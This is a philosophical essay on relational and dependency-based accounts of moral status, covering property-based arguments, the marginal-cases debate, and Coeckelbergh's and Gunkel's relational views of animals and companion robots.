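# Relational and dependency-based accounts of moral status

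## What is moral status, and what would make it relational?

A being has moral status if it counts in moral reasoning. Adult humans have moral status and pebbles do not, but philosophers disagree about embryos, animals, ecosystems and machines. Most theories trace moral status to a feature a being has in itself, such as the ability to feel pain or to reason. Relational accounts hold that it arises from a being's relations to others, such as whose child it is, whom it lives with, and how people speak of it and treat it. Dependency-based accounts focus on one such relation, a being's need for someone else's care.

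Philosophers came to these accounts from different starting points. Eva Feder Kittay wrote about people with severe cognitive disabilities and their caregivers. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel wanted a better way of thinking about nonhuman beings, including robots. Andrew I. Cohen connects moral standing with dependency, working from contractarianism, the theory that derives moral duties from what rational agents would agree to.

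People already treat an animal according to their relationship with it. Delon (2015), in *Against Moral Intrinsicalism*, gives the example of mice. A pet mouse gets a name and affection, a laboratory mouse gets careful and mostly anonymous handling before it dies in an experiment, and people drive off or kill the mouse in the pantry. All three may have the same kind of mind. On the usual view in animal ethics, treating them differently is inconsistent. Someone who accepts a relational account can reply that at least part of the difference in treatment may reflect a real moral difference.

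### Status, standing and duties

Writers use "moral status" and "moral standing" in overlapping ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* treats them as synonyms for mattering morally for one's own sake. It is useful to give "status" a wider meaning than "standing", covering anything that counts in moral reasoning in some way, because some things count even though nobody can wrong them. Delon, drawing on the philosopher Frances Kamm, gives the example of the Mona Lisa. People plausibly ought not to treat the painting as a disposable commodity, but they owe it nothing because it has no welfare.

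A being has moral standing when someone owes it consideration directly, so that withholding that consideration wrongs the being. Such a duty is called a directed duty. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) give the example that someone who gratuitously harms a person does wrong and also wrongs that person, whereas someone who wrecks a working car wrongs the owner and not the car. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel often use "moral status" and "moral standing" interchangeably, usually to mean standing.

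A moral agent can deliberate about right and wrong and answer for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Most adults are both, while a newborn is only a patient. Jones, in *Animal Cognition and Moral Status*, reserves "patient" for beings that are not agents at all, such as a wolf, which bears no blame for killing cattle. The broader usage is useful because it covers every being with moral standing under one word.

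Immanuel Kant denied that animals are patients in this sense. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, he considers a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. According to Kant, the man fails in no duty to the dog, because the dog cannot judge. But he damages his own humanity, and Kant thinks people who are cruel to animals grow hard towards other people. The man's duty not to shoot the dog is therefore indirect, because he owes it to human beings.

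DeGrazia and Millum object to views of this kind with the example of a bird that is nobody's pet. Someone beats it to death where no one will ever find out. No owner loses property and nobody takes offence, yet the beating seems plainly wrong, and they think only the bird's own status can explain why. Kant could still reply that the person coarsens his own character, even in secret. But it is hard to see why beating a bird should coarsen anyone more than beating a carpet does, unless the bird's pain already matters morally.

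### The property-based argument

How do philosophers usually decide which beings have status? Coeckelbergh reduced the procedure to three lines, which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set out again:

1. Property P suffices for moral status S.
2. Entity E has property P.
3. Therefore entity E has moral status S.

The argument's first premise is a moral claim and its second is a factual one, so two people can agree about which property matters and still disagree about whether a crab has it. The argument can only show that a being has moral status. Showing that a being lacks it requires the further premise that nothing without P has moral status. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a philosophy blog, stresses that a critic who dislikes one choice of P can substitute another, such as the capacity for conversation, without changing the argument's form.

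Four candidates for P dominate the literature. Peter Singer chooses sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience, and holds that similar interests should get equal weight whoever has them. Tom Regan chooses the more demanding property of being a "subject of a life", which has beliefs, desires, memory, a sense of its own future and a welfare that matters to it, whatever use others have for it. Kant chooses rational agency, the capacity to set ends by practical reasoning, which he thought gives every rational being a dignity beyond price or use. DeGrazia and Millum treat personhood as a sufficient condition. They take the idea from John Locke, for whom a person is a thinking being that can consider itself as the same being at different times, and they interpret it as having a life story, however implicit. They do not think personhood is necessary, since a newborn has moral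 status but no life story yet. In their own theory, sentience determines who has moral status, and personhood adds rights that block appeals to the greater good.

All these are intrinsic properties, which a thing has in itself. A thing has a relational property only through its connection with something else. An article from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, illustrates the difference with a man whose cat is sitting in his lap. Having a lap is an intrinsic property of the man, but having the cat in it is relational, because he would lose that property if the cat walked off, even though nothing in him had changed.

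The three lines don't require P to be intrinsic. The argument is equally valid if P is "being someone's child." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even "being human" is relational, since it consists in belonging to a kind. The property-based accounts that relational theorists oppose therefore add a requirement that P be something a being has in itself.

Animal ethics has a similar restriction. James Rachels named "moral individualism" the view that how one may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics and not on the groups it belongs to. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, notes that this leaves it unclear whether other relational properties, such as being a certain person's child, may count. He thinks they may, within limits. Agent-relative reasons apply only to people in a certain position, such as a parent's reason to put her own child first. Agent-neutral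 reasons can apply to anyone. McMahan holds that relationships give reasons only to the people in them, and that moral status must come from intrinsic properties because it gives reasons to everyone.

On this division, a father has two separate reasons not to kill his daughter. One comes from her moral status, and every stranger has it too. The other is a special obligation, a duty he has to her and not to other children, because he is her father. This explains why it might be worse for him to kill her than to kill a neighbour's child, even though the two children have equal status. Relational theorists who want relationships to affect status itself have to explain why this division is wrong or how it is compatible with their view.

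### Thresholds and scales

Even if philosophers agreed on P, they would still have to decide whether having more of it brings more status, because most candidates come in degrees. Some animals feel more than others, and some people reason better than others. Under a threshold criterion, a being has a given status once it has enough of the property, and further amounts make no difference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the property is the capacity to value things, and a being that can appreciate one valuable thing on rare occasions has the same status as one that appreciates many things all the time. Under a scalar criterion, more of the property brings more status. Shelly Kagan defends a view like this, on which an elephant's interests count for more than a lizard's comparable interests.

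*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, a 2025 paper, distinguishes degrees of moral status from degrees of the property that confers it, which are easily confused. Regan's property comes in degrees, but he gives every subject of a life equal status. Mixed views give equal status to all persons above a line and use a sliding scale for the animals below it.

Egalitarians want a threshold for persons because a scale would rank people. If status rose with intelligence, clever people would have a stronger right to life than dull ones, which hardly anyone accepts. Egalitarians want everyone above the threshold to have full moral status, the highest degree, which includes very strong protection against killing and other interference. In *Challenges to Human Equality*, McMahan describes the liberal version of this outlook, which holds that all humans are moral equals and that animals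 are not our equals. He finds two difficulties in it. Its defenders need a morally significant intrinsic difference between all humans and all animals, and they must explain how all humans can be equals when some have psychological capacities no higher than those of certain animals.

The line is also hard to justify. Suppose that a certain degree of rational capacity earns full status. A being just below that degree then has a much lower status than one just above it, though their capacities barely differ. Many philosophers reply that the line is merely vague, like the line between bald and not bald. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that vagueness is a different problem. A threshold is vague if there is no fact about which side some cases fall on, and arbitrary if nobody can give a sufficient reason for placing it at one degree rather than another. The paper proposes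 that the threshold mark only a modest step in status, with large differences coming from how far beings lie from it. A serious drawback is that nobody who accepts this proposal can consistently hold both that persons are equals and that they rank far above animals.

Relational accounts face this choice too. Relationships vary in strength, and a child takes a more active part in one than a fetus does. Someone who derives standing from relationships must therefore say whether any relationship of the right kind is enough, or whether standing is scalar, meaning that it comes in degrees, and increases with the strength of the relationship.

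### Four meanings of "relational"

Philosophers call moral standing relational for at least four reasons, which an example helps to separate. Imagine two dogs from the same litter. One lives with a family, and the other lives feral at the edge of the same town. Suppose their minds are still identical, so they feel the same pains, remember equally well and are equally able to grow attached to someone. The family also owns a social robot, a machine built to interact with people, and we can suppose it feels nothing. It greets the children by name and follows them around, and the family treats it as a companion.

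If P is sentience, the property-based argument gives the two dogs equal standing. If sentience is also necessary for standing, the robot has none. Strangers may still have an extra reason to be careful with the family's dog, and even with the robot, because the family would mind. McMahan similarly says that Martians who come across people's pets have an indirect reason to treat the animals well, out of respect for the owners.

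The claim that standing is always standing with somebody means that whenever a being has standing, some agent owes it consideration. This is a claim about structure, and Cohen's formal analysis of standing has the same structure. The claim does not specify why anyone owes anything, so it is compatible with every property-based view. A follower of Singer can say that each moral agent owes it to each dog to count its suffering, because each dog can suffer. (Utilitarians do not need directed duties but can easily add them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.) A Kantian can keep the same structure, base the duty on rational agency, and conclude that nobody owes either dog anything directly. Some contractarians go further and let standing vary from pair to pair, so that a dog might have standing in relation to the family and none in relation to the neighbours. That variation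 comes from their theory of why duties arise, and is not required by the claim that duties are owed by someone to someone.

A relationship may also be the ground of a being's standing, the reason it has standing at all. Kittay takes being someone's child to be sufficient for full moral status. For Bonnie Steinbock, the same tie only raises the status of a being that already has some. On accounts like these, the two dogs can differ in status. Few people could believe that a passer-by who kicked the feral dog for fun would not wrong it, but that would follow if companionship were necessary for standing. Most relational accounts avoid this implication by treating the relationship as a second route to status, alongside mental capacities. Both dogs then have whatever status sentience gives them, and the family's dog has something in addition. Delon argues for a position of this general kind, while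 McMahan would count the addition as the family's special obligation and leave the dog's status unchanged.

Whether a relationship can give the robot moral status depends on what counts as a relationship. If treating a thing as a companion makes it one, the robot qualifies and may even have a stronger claim than the feral dog. If both companions must have lives that can go well or badly for them, the robot doesn't qualify, and the account again relies on a mental property, this time as a condition for the relationship.

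Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are concerned with how people ascribe moral status. On their account, people already treat an entity as someone or as something in the course of meeting it, talking about it and living with it, and only afterwards cite its properties to justify the status they have given it. Coeckelbergh adds that social relations, language and technology shape how an entity appears to people before they judge its status, and that declaring a status helps to create it.

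A disowned child shows the difference between ascription and ground. She remains her parents' child whatever they say, so if that tie confers status, she keeps it. If status came only from practices of recognition, it could weaken as people stopped recognising her. On the ascription view, the family's dog in the town has its standing through its name, its place by the stove and the talk of "one of us", while the feral dog stands lower as long as people there class it with the vermin. If they began to name it and feed it, its standing would rise without any change in its mind. The robot could also acquire standing this way, whatever it does or does not feel. One household's habits might not be enough, however, since Gunkel and Coeckelbergh describe the status that such practices establish as a social fact with some stability, beyond what any individual thinks or wants.

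In the last meaning, a being has moral status because it is able to enter relationships, whether or not it is in any. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum defend an account close to this. They argue that a baby who plays at returning a parent's smile is already following a rule in an incomplete way, guided by someone who wants her to learn to reason, and that her ability to do this raises her status. The activity needs a partner, but the baby has the ability even without one, just as a squash player can have the ability to play on a day without an opponent. Such an account is itself property-based, with the capacity for relationships as the property P. It gives two dogs with identical minds the same status, even if one is feral and has never met a kind person. (On Jaworska and Tannenbaum's version, neither dog gains the higher status, since a dog can flourish fully without learning to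 reason.) The robot's status depends on whether greeting people on cue amounts to relating to them, not on the family's fondness for it.

Some abilities and liabilities, though, depend partly on a being's relationships or surroundings. Elizabeth Anderson makes the capacity for mutual accommodation a condition of having rights, and a rat may be able to live on terms only with people who love rats. Delon makes a similar point about vulnerability. Two exact duplicates of a vase are equally fragile wherever they are, but two exact duplicates of an animal can differ in how vulnerable they are because one faces dangers that the other does not. Dependency, a being's inability to survive or do well without care or restraint from another, also varies with circumstances. A family's dog may go hungry within days if the family leaves, while its feral littermate can find food in bins. In a hard winter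 with no bins, the feral dog may need someone just as badly.

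## What is wrong with deciding moral status by properties?

Most people who have thought about the matter believe that an animal's moral status should depend on what it can feel or understand, but people seldom act that way. They eat pigs, which can feel pain, and treat dogs as companions or even as children. *Facing Animals* (Coeckelbergh and Gunkel 2014) starts from this mismatch. A follower of Singer would tell people to change how they treat pigs, but Coeckelbergh and Gunkel first ask how people come to give animals status, and they argue that the property-based method is itself at fault.

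They criticize Singer, Regan and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian who bases concern for animals partly on the animal nature that humans share with them. They credit Singer with making suffering central to practical debates about animals. But they complain that people who use the method judge everyone else by comparison with humans, rely on states of mind that nobody can observe, leave a moral decision to science as if it were a neutral one, and mostly repeat decisions that their society made before they were born. The problem of defining the property also comes up when they discuss lobsters, though they don't list it separately.

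The philosopher John Danaher, who assessed their paper in 2018, thinks none of these complaints is fatal. In his view, nobody can avoid starting from human experience or inferring minds from behaviour, and the complaints about science and inherited custom concern only how people have used the method or might use it. He is mostly right, but he understates the problem of how much evidence people demand before accepting that an animal suffers.

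### Choosing the property

The complaint about taking humans as the measure concerns the way philosophers choose the property. It can be put as an argument:

1. Singer and Regan begin with something that matters in human life, such as suffering, and then look for it in animals.
2. A test made in this way admits other beings only as far as they resemble humans.
3. Resemblance to humans is not a good reason for giving a being moral status.
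4. Therefore the test gives moral status for a bad reason.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel distinguish their objection from the charge of speciesism, Singer's word for discounting an interest because of the species of the being that has it. They argue that even Singer, who opposes speciesism, starts with humans and works outwards. They fear this can turn into what the environmental ethicist Thomas Birch called "imperial power mongering".

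The conclusion doesn't follow, because how people discover that something matters doesn't determine why it matters. People learn that pain is bad from their own toothaches, but that doesn't mean pain is bad because it is human. Singer chose suffering because any being that can suffer, human or not, has an interest in not suffering. An octopus capable of philosophy could arrive at the same reason from its own injuries. Still, people who know only their own sort of experience might overlook a being whose life goes well or badly in a way that no human life does, so the complaint does give them a reason to look for more properties than the familiar ones.

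Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also ask how anyone knows that a class of entities deserves a particular status. Philosophers disagree about which properties confer moral status, but the capacity to feel pain is a better candidate than a forked tongue, because pain matters to whoever is in pain and it is hard to see why a forked tongue should matter to anyone. Choosing between sentience and rational agency is harder, and the choice can determine whether a newborn has moral status, since newborns are sentient but not rational agents. Philosophers try to settle it as they settle other moral questions, by comparing reasons and testing them on cases.

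### Defining the property

A lobster may make a sound as a cook boils it alive. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel ask whether the sound means that the lobster is suffering or is only a reflex, whether a reflex might count morally anyway, and how complex a nervous system must be before it can produce pain. Some of these questions are about the lobster. Others are partly about what "pain" means, and no dissection could settle those. A critic might therefore argue:

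1. Nobody can apply a test for moral status without an agreed definition of the property.
2. Nobody has an agreed definition of pain or sentience.
3. Therefore nobody can apply the test.

The first premise is too strong. Doctors know that pneumonia is bad for health even though they have no agreed definition of health. Similarly, a dog with a crushed paw is in pain by any reasonable definition, and a brick is not. The lack of a definition is a problem in less clear cases, such as lobsters and fish, and perhaps plants, which a few philosophers have brought into the debate.

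Coeckelbergh has also asked how anyone could draw sharp boundaries between kinds of entity. This is a fair challenge to a threshold criterion, but a scalar criterion needs no sharp boundary.

### Detecting it in another being

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel give most space to the problem of other minds, the old philosophical puzzle of how anyone can know that another being has experiences at all. They compare the search for suffering to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading people's inner capacities from their faces. They grant that animal scientists today have no such ambitions, but even a brain scan shows only something outward from which the scientist must infer the experience. Their argument has this form:

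1. On Singer's and Regan's accounts, a being's status depends on its inner states.
2. Others can observe only its body and behaviour.
3. No inference from body and behaviour to inner states is certain.
4. Therefore nobody can be certain which beings have moral status.

Someone could accept all of this and still decide moral status by properties. The argument counts against doing so only if a test that nobody can apply with certainty is a bad test, and that is false. Jurors can't look into a defendant's mind, but it still matters a great deal whether he meant to kill, and nobody proposes removing intention from the law of murder because it is hard to prove. Uncertainty about a property is troubling only if the property is relevant, so a cook who worries about whether lobsters feel pain already assumes that their pain would matter.

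Coeckelbergh and Gunkel expect the reply that people live comfortably with the same uncertainty about each other's minds. They answer that animals are a harder case, because scientists would not still be studying whether fish suffer if the answer were obvious. They also accept that doubt about other minds comes in degrees. This concession helps their opponents, because people can act on probabilities even when they are uncertain. Jeff Sebo argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that a being with a non-negligible chance of mattering morally should get at least some consideration.

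Suppose a cook thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a lobster feels pain when boiled, and that stunning it first would take a minute. If the pain would be severe, a one-in-five chance of preventing it is well worth a minute of her time. Stunning the lobster doesn't require her to treat it as if it certainly suffers. She might still reasonably boil it if sparing it meant that a child went hungry.

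One difficulty with this way of deciding is that the cook needs a basis for her estimate of one in five, and experts may disagree widely about the figure. Another is that very small probabilities add up across billions of insects, so someone has to decide when a chance is small enough to ignore. Biologists can help estimate the chance, but they can't determine from biology alone how large it must be before people have to act on it.

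### Who sets the test?

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel argue that scientific findings about suffering are less neutral than they look. To rule that an animal suffers, on their view, is to decide that it is a "who" and not a "what". The distinction comes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. As an argument:

1. Whoever rules on whether a being suffers decides whether it belongs to the moral community.
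2. That decision is a moral act.
3. Therefore scientists who rule on suffering perform a moral act, although people take their findings to be morally neutral.

The first premise combines finding that a being has a property with deciding that the property matters morally. A biologist can find that crabs feel pain without deciding that pain matters, and someone who thinks animal pain doesn't matter could accept every such finding and still boil crabs. The claim that pain matters is the moral premise of the property-based argument, and anyone can challenge it.

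But how much evidence to demand is a moral question, and here the complaint has force. A regulator who waits for proof before banning the boiling of live crabs risks letting them suffer, while one who acts on weaker evidence risks imposing a pointless rule on restaurants. She can't find out by experiment which mistake is worse. A standard of proof can therefore favour one side while looking purely technical, even if everyone has agreed on the property and measured it honestly. Danaher would call this a fault in how people use the method, and they can correct it by stating and defending their standard. But everyone who uses the method has to set some standard, so the problem will recur.

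Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's remaining complaint is that most decisions about moral status were made long ago. A child who grows up in a household that eats meat and keeps a dog can question these practices only after taking part in them. Societies once classed women, children and slaves as less than full persons and treated them as property. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh add that powerful groups have usually dictated who has moral standing, and hope to replace this with mutual recognition. A critic could conclude from this history that anyone who keeps testing for properties will keep excluding beings unjustly.

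*Facing Animals* illustrates the danger with a story that the conservationist Aldo Leopold took from Homer. Back from Troy, Odysseus hangs a dozen slave girls on one rope because he suspects them of misbehaving while he was away. In Leopold's telling, the hanging raised no question of right and wrong because the girls were property.

The story is poor evidence against a test by properties. Odysseus need not have doubted that the girls could think and suffer. In Leopold's telling, they counted for nothing because they belonged to him, and belonging to someone is a relation. If he had applied Singer's test, he would have had to count their suffering equally with his own. The complaint fits other cases better, since defenders of slavery and of male rule often claimed that slaves and women were deficient in reason. Those claims were false, though, and under a test by properties, anyone can refute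 them with evidence.

### Humans who lack the property

An older objection is more serious for some property-based accounts. Bauer and Svolba present it as a dilemma in *Justice at the Margins*. People who think it is acceptable to own and eat animals usually cite human rationality as the difference. But infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities are no more rational than some animals. So either it is acceptable to treat these humans as people treat animals, which nearly everyone finds repugnant, or a lack of rationality does not justify the way people treat animals. Replacing rationality with language or moral judgment doesn't help, because any mental capacity demanding enough to exclude every animal excludes some humans too.

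Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases. Oscar Horta prefers the term "species overlap" because he thinks "marginal" draws attention to capacities and away from relationships. Singer can accept the argument, since infants and pigs can both suffer, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to place all humans above all animals.

Carl Cohen, who is not the Andrew I. Cohen who writes about dependency, tried to solve it by appealing to kinds. He denied that animals have rights, on the ground that they lack the capacity for free moral judgment, meaning the ability to understand duties and to put them before one's own interests. He agreed that some humans lack it as well, but held that moral judgment is not a test to give to humans one at a time. Nobis (2004), in *Carl Cohen’s ‘Kind’ Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, reconstructs the reasoning like this:

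1. Any individual whose kind has the capacity for free moral judgment has moral rights.
2. Humans who lack the capacity still belong to a kind that has it.
3. Therefore these humans have moral rights.

A rat, by contrast, has no rights on Cohen's view because its kind lacks the capacity. Bauer and Svolba point out that a New York court reasoned similarly in 2014, when it refused a chimpanzee the rights of a legal person. The court conceded that some humans are less able than others to bear legal duties, but thought it enough that humans can bear them collectively.

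Nobis objects that every individual belongs to many kinds. An infant is a human being, but she is also a sentient being, and so is a rat. Some sentient beings can make moral judgments, so by Cohen's reasoning the rat has rights too. The infant is also a thing on Earth, and most things on Earth can't make moral judgments, so by the same reasoning she has no rights. Cohen could insist that only the biological kind counts, but according to Nobis, Cohen gives no reason why it should.

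Nobis also rejects the underlying principle that an individual can gain a moral property because others in its group have what qualifies them for it. A student who has failed every exam does not pass the course just because her classmates did well, and someone who visits a prison does not acquire a life sentence.

A defender of Cohen could reply that a species is a less arbitrary grouping than "things on Earth" or the people inside a prison. Species membership helps explain why a child born blind is missing something and an earthworm is not. Bauer and Svolba consider a similar defence, on which a human who never develops reason has suffered a misfortune, while a mouse without reason has not. They see some truth in this but don't think it can support a difference in status. The human's misfortune doesn't make a painful experiment hurt her more, and bad luck doesn't by itself give anyone a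 stronger claim to respect.

The defender might add that it is wrong to exploit misfortune. In reply, Bauer and Svolba imagine someone who sincerely regrets the condition of people who will never be rational, and who proposes testing drugs on them so that some good comes of it. They think the proposal is abominable because these people already have rights against being used in this way, so the misfortune cannot be the source of those rights.

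Cohen's account was in effect partly relational, because he made an infant's rights depend on her connection with other humans. But he lacked a reason why that connection matters. Bauer and Svolba look for one in the social contract, and relational theorists such as Kittay look for one in family ties.

### What a relational account would have to do better

A relational account of moral status must still choose which relations count, as the example of Odysseus and the slave girls shows. If companionship confers moral standing and ownership does not, a relational theorist must explain why. It is not enough to say that companionship is a relation, because ownership is one too.

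Relations may be easier to detect than minds. For example, anyone can find out whether a family has named its dog. But this advantage disappears if a relationship counts only when both parties have experiences.

Relational accounts could also be charged with taking humans as the measure. Barrow argues in *Thinking unwise* (2022) that Gunkel's approach is human-centred, because humans have to assess each case from their own perspective. He adds that it gives too little guidance about what to do. Danaher thinks that emphasising relations makes humans more central than Singer or Regan did. People might excuse themselves from caring about cows because they don't name them or let them into the house, whereas a test for suffering would count against that excuse.

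A relational account also has to protect the humans whom a test for rationality leaves out. It may protect an infant whose parents love her, but it must give the same protection to one whom nobody wants.

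## How does Coeckelbergh derive moral standing from relations?

Coeckelbergh came to the relational view through a practical question about robots. In 2010 he observed that people would soon live with companion and nursing robots that were not conscious and could not feel anything. He asked whether people might still owe some robots a degree of moral consideration well short of rights.

### Consideration without consciousness

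Deontologists, who base ethics on duties and rights, would ask whether a robot seal is the kind of being that has rights. Utilitarians, who aim to increase happiness and reduce suffering, would ask whether it can suffer. The seal fails both tests. Virtue ethics looks more promising because it concerns the character of the person who acts. A virtue ethicist can hold that a compassionate person would not kick the seal, whether or not it feels anything.

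Coeckelbergh raised two objections to this. First, a virtue ethicist has to explain why compassion makes sense towards a dog and not towards a doormat, and the explanation will probably refer to features of dogs. Second, if compassion matters only because it makes people better, someone could practise it on one pet and neglect every other animal. He thought at least some of the reason for treating a being well should come from that being. He concluded that all three theories depend on features of either the robot or the human, and so share the difficulties of the property-based method.

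His own proposal replaced the features a robot really has with the features it appears to have to the people who deal with it. He took this idea from phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that studies things as people experience them. A visitor to a nursing home may see the seal as a toy, while a resident who strokes it every evening sees a companion. The reasoning can be set out as an argument:

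1. People can know an entity only as it appears to them.
2. How it appears depends on their social relations with it and on the society they live in.
3. People should give an entity consideration according to the features it appears to have.
4. Therefore the consideration they should give it depends partly on social relations.

Coeckelbergh supported the third premise, the moral one, mainly by arguing that the alternatives fail. It needs more support, because appearances can mislead. If the seal squeaks when its battery runs low and the resident hears it as distress, she has a reason to find out what is wrong, but the squeak alone probably doesn't give her a duty to the seal.

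On this proposal, nobody can say what people owe robots in general. A household robot and a factory robot might be equally intelligent, but only the household robot takes part in a family's life. Coeckelbergh suggested "soft rights" for household robots, though he worried that the phrase made ordinary rights look like the proper standard. He took the same approach to pigs. Before asking what kind of animal a pig is, he wanted to compare how people relate to pigs in the meat industry with how they relate to pets. The comparison doesn't show which relationship should change.

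### What makes an ascription possible

A theorist who replaces properties with relations still has to say which relations an entity has and which of them matter. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) admits that "relations" could become one more abstraction that philosophers impose on a being. In his book *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), he therefore asks what must already be in place before anyone can see a pig as having one status or another, rather than which status the pig has.

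Philosophers call such a question transcendental, Kant's term for inquiries into what makes a kind of experience or judgment possible. Coeckelbergh's book examines several of these "conditions of possibility". Gunkel (2013), in a review titled *Mark Coeckelbergh*, considers the change of question a paradigm shift in moral philosophy.

Language is one of the things that shape moral standing in Coeckelbergh's account. People usually call a robot "it" or "a machine", but a family that says "he" and "our companion" has begun to treat the robot as someone. Coeckelbergh thinks that even a philosopher who asks about the moral standing of "machines" has leaned towards an answer by choosing that word.

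Social life matters because people rarely encounter an entity on their own. In a nursing home, the staff may encourage a resident to talk to her robot seal, or her daughter may find it embarrassing, and either reaction affects what the seal can be for the resident. Such reactions rest on what Coeckelbergh, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, calls a form of life, the shared background of practices and understandings that people grow into before they can agree or disagree with it.

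Technology affects which beings people meet and in what condition. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh give the example of industrial farming, which turns animals into raw materials for food and clothing. A worker who looks after thousands of pigs with automatic feeders has little chance to get to know one, and the shopper who buys the pork never meets the animal.

Habits matter too, because many moral responses are bodily. In another review titled *Mark Coeckelbergh*, Jac Swart (2013) explains that for Coeckelbergh morality is a "body game" as well as a language game, and that people don't fully control their responses. For example, a woman who has always kept dogs may crouch and hold out her hand to an unfamiliar one before forming any opinion about its mind. Coeckelbergh counts this kind of skill as moral knowledge.

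Where a thing is can change how people see it. A robot that shares a family's home may come to seem like a companion, while the same model in a warehouse is equipment. Fences and walls have a similar effect on how people see animals, because they separate domestic animals from wild ones. The book also discusses religion. Someone who grew up with the Shinto idea that objects, including man-made ones, can have spirits may find it less odd to greet a robot than someone who learned that only humans have souls.

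Coeckelbergh concludes that moral change has to grow. He thinks philosophers can influence who belongs to the moral community but can't settle it by argument. This helps explain why people who accept that pigs suffer go on eating them. It also means that a campaigner might achieve more by getting visitors into pig sheds than by publishing another argument that pigs have moral status.

In 2013 Coeckelbergh wrote that nobody can simply declare who is part of "us". A decade later, in *How to do robots with words*, he took up the theory that people use language to do things as well as to describe them, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. His view that declaring a status helps to create it comes from this theory. The two positions are compatible if a declaration works only among people who are ready to accept it, just as the registrar's words work only where the institution of marriage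 exists. *Is moral status done with words?* (2024) objects that individual declarations are likely to fail because they don't fit the conventions of moral discourse. People do usually say "you shouldn't hurt that octopus", and hardly ever "I hereby give that octopus moral status".

### Descartes and the robot seal

Coeckelbergh calls the property-based method Cartesian for two reasons. First, René Descartes separated the human soul from everything else and grouped animals with machines. People who inherit this division can dismiss a being by calling it a mere machine. Second, Descartes looked for certainty by doubting everything except his own thinking. Philosophers also look for certainty when they want proof that a robot or a lobster has a mind before they will give it moral consideration.

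The philosopher Steve Torrance pointed out that Coeckelbergh's own doubts about other minds were Cartesian in the second sense. Coeckelbergh accepted this and replied that people don't need certainty, because they already know an entity by dealing with it. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't put it fully into words. A farmer may notice that a pig is unwell before she can say how she knows.

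This is a sensible reply, but it weakens his case against deciding moral status by properties. If the farmer can tell from long acquaintance that the pig is in pain, she has detected the property Singer cares about. Acquaintance also doesn't help in every case. The nursing home resident knows how her seal moves when she strokes it, but after a year of stroking it she still won't know whether it feels anything.

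Coeckelbergh proposes a moral hermeneutics instead of a test for properties. Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation, originally of texts, and he wants people to interpret their encounters with an entity in a similar way. They would listen to those who design robots and those who live with them, and learn from stories about particular encounters as well as from arguments. They would not treat any single way of seeing the robot, including as a "mere machine", as authoritative in advance.

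Coeckelbergh takes Donna Haraway's writing about humans and animals as a model. Haraway complains that Derrida, in his account of standing naked in front of his cat, wrote about his own nakedness and left out how he and the cat greeted each other. Coeckelbergh wants similar attention to particular robots. Someone may feel for a moment that a humanlike robot is watching her. If she immediately tells herself that it is only a machine, she may never work out what the experience meant.

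Coeckelbergh uses this approach to explain a gap between belief and behaviour. People who own Pleo, a robot dinosaur, or who use Paro, a robot seal for elderly patients, usually know that it is a machine. Yet they stroke it, talk to it as they would to a baby and take care not to drop it. Coeckelbergh explains both the belief and the behaviour by relations. Modern culture divides the world into people and things, which makes it hard to think of the robot as more than a machine, but living with it every day draws people into treating it as a companion. Anyone who thinks the robot has one correct status, by contrast, will probably call this behaviour childish.

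A property theorist can explain the gap more simply. People respond to big eyes and soft cries before they have time to reflect, much as they weep at films about fictional characters. Filmgoers need not be irrational to react this way, and nobody infers from their tears that the characters have moral standing. So the gap is not good evidence that relationships confer standing. Coeckelbergh doesn't claim that it is, and he says he is making no claim about the moral status of robots. He also doubts that people will ever have a full ethical relationship with one.

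### Kant's dog

In *Why Care About Robots?* (2018), Coeckelbergh recommended less certainty and more caution about moral standing. By 2021 he had admitted that the practical consequences of the relational approach were unclear. The approach could help explain how someone comes to care about a teddy bear, but this care didn't seem to justify giving the bear moral standing.

He responded with four arguments for what he called indirect moral standing. His model was the indirect duty that Kant saw in the case of the old dog. Coeckelbergh left open whether a robot has any standing of its own, and looked for reasons in the humans around it. He held that any one of these reasons would be enough:

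- **Character.** Someone who tortures a robot may be corrupting his character, as he or other people see it, and may go on to treat humans badly.
- **Attachment.** A patient may take comfort from a care robot, and a visitor who respects her feelings won't hit it.
- **Cooperation.** A blind person needs her guide dog, so anyone who harms the dog harms her. The same goes for a robot that is someone's partner in work or play, provided that the activity is a good one.
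- **Doubt.** A dog owner in Kant's time may have believed that dogs were things but sometimes wondered. He would have done well to be cautious and spare the dog.

If having moral standing means that others can wrong you, the first three arguments don't give the robot moral standing. On those arguments, the visitor who hits the care robot wrongs the patient, not the robot. If the patient died and nobody else cared about the robot or needed it, the visitor could smash it without wronging anyone, unless doing so made him crueller.

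In the argument from doubt, by contrast, the cautious dog owner wants to avoid wronging the dog. This makes sense only if the dog might have standing of its own, perhaps because it can suffer. Coeckelbergh calls the argument indirect because it starts from a human being's doubt, but the doubt matters because of what might be true of the dog. If the doubt itself were what mattered, an owner who had never wondered about his dog would have had less reason to spare it.

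Coeckelbergh also applied the arguments to humans. Suppose propaganda has convinced a woman that members of some group are not human, and then she meets a man from that group and begins to doubt this. The argument from doubt gives her a reason to protect him immediately, even if she still believes most of what she has heard. This is probably the best case for his approach, because an argument from human rights would not persuade her until she accepted that the man was human.

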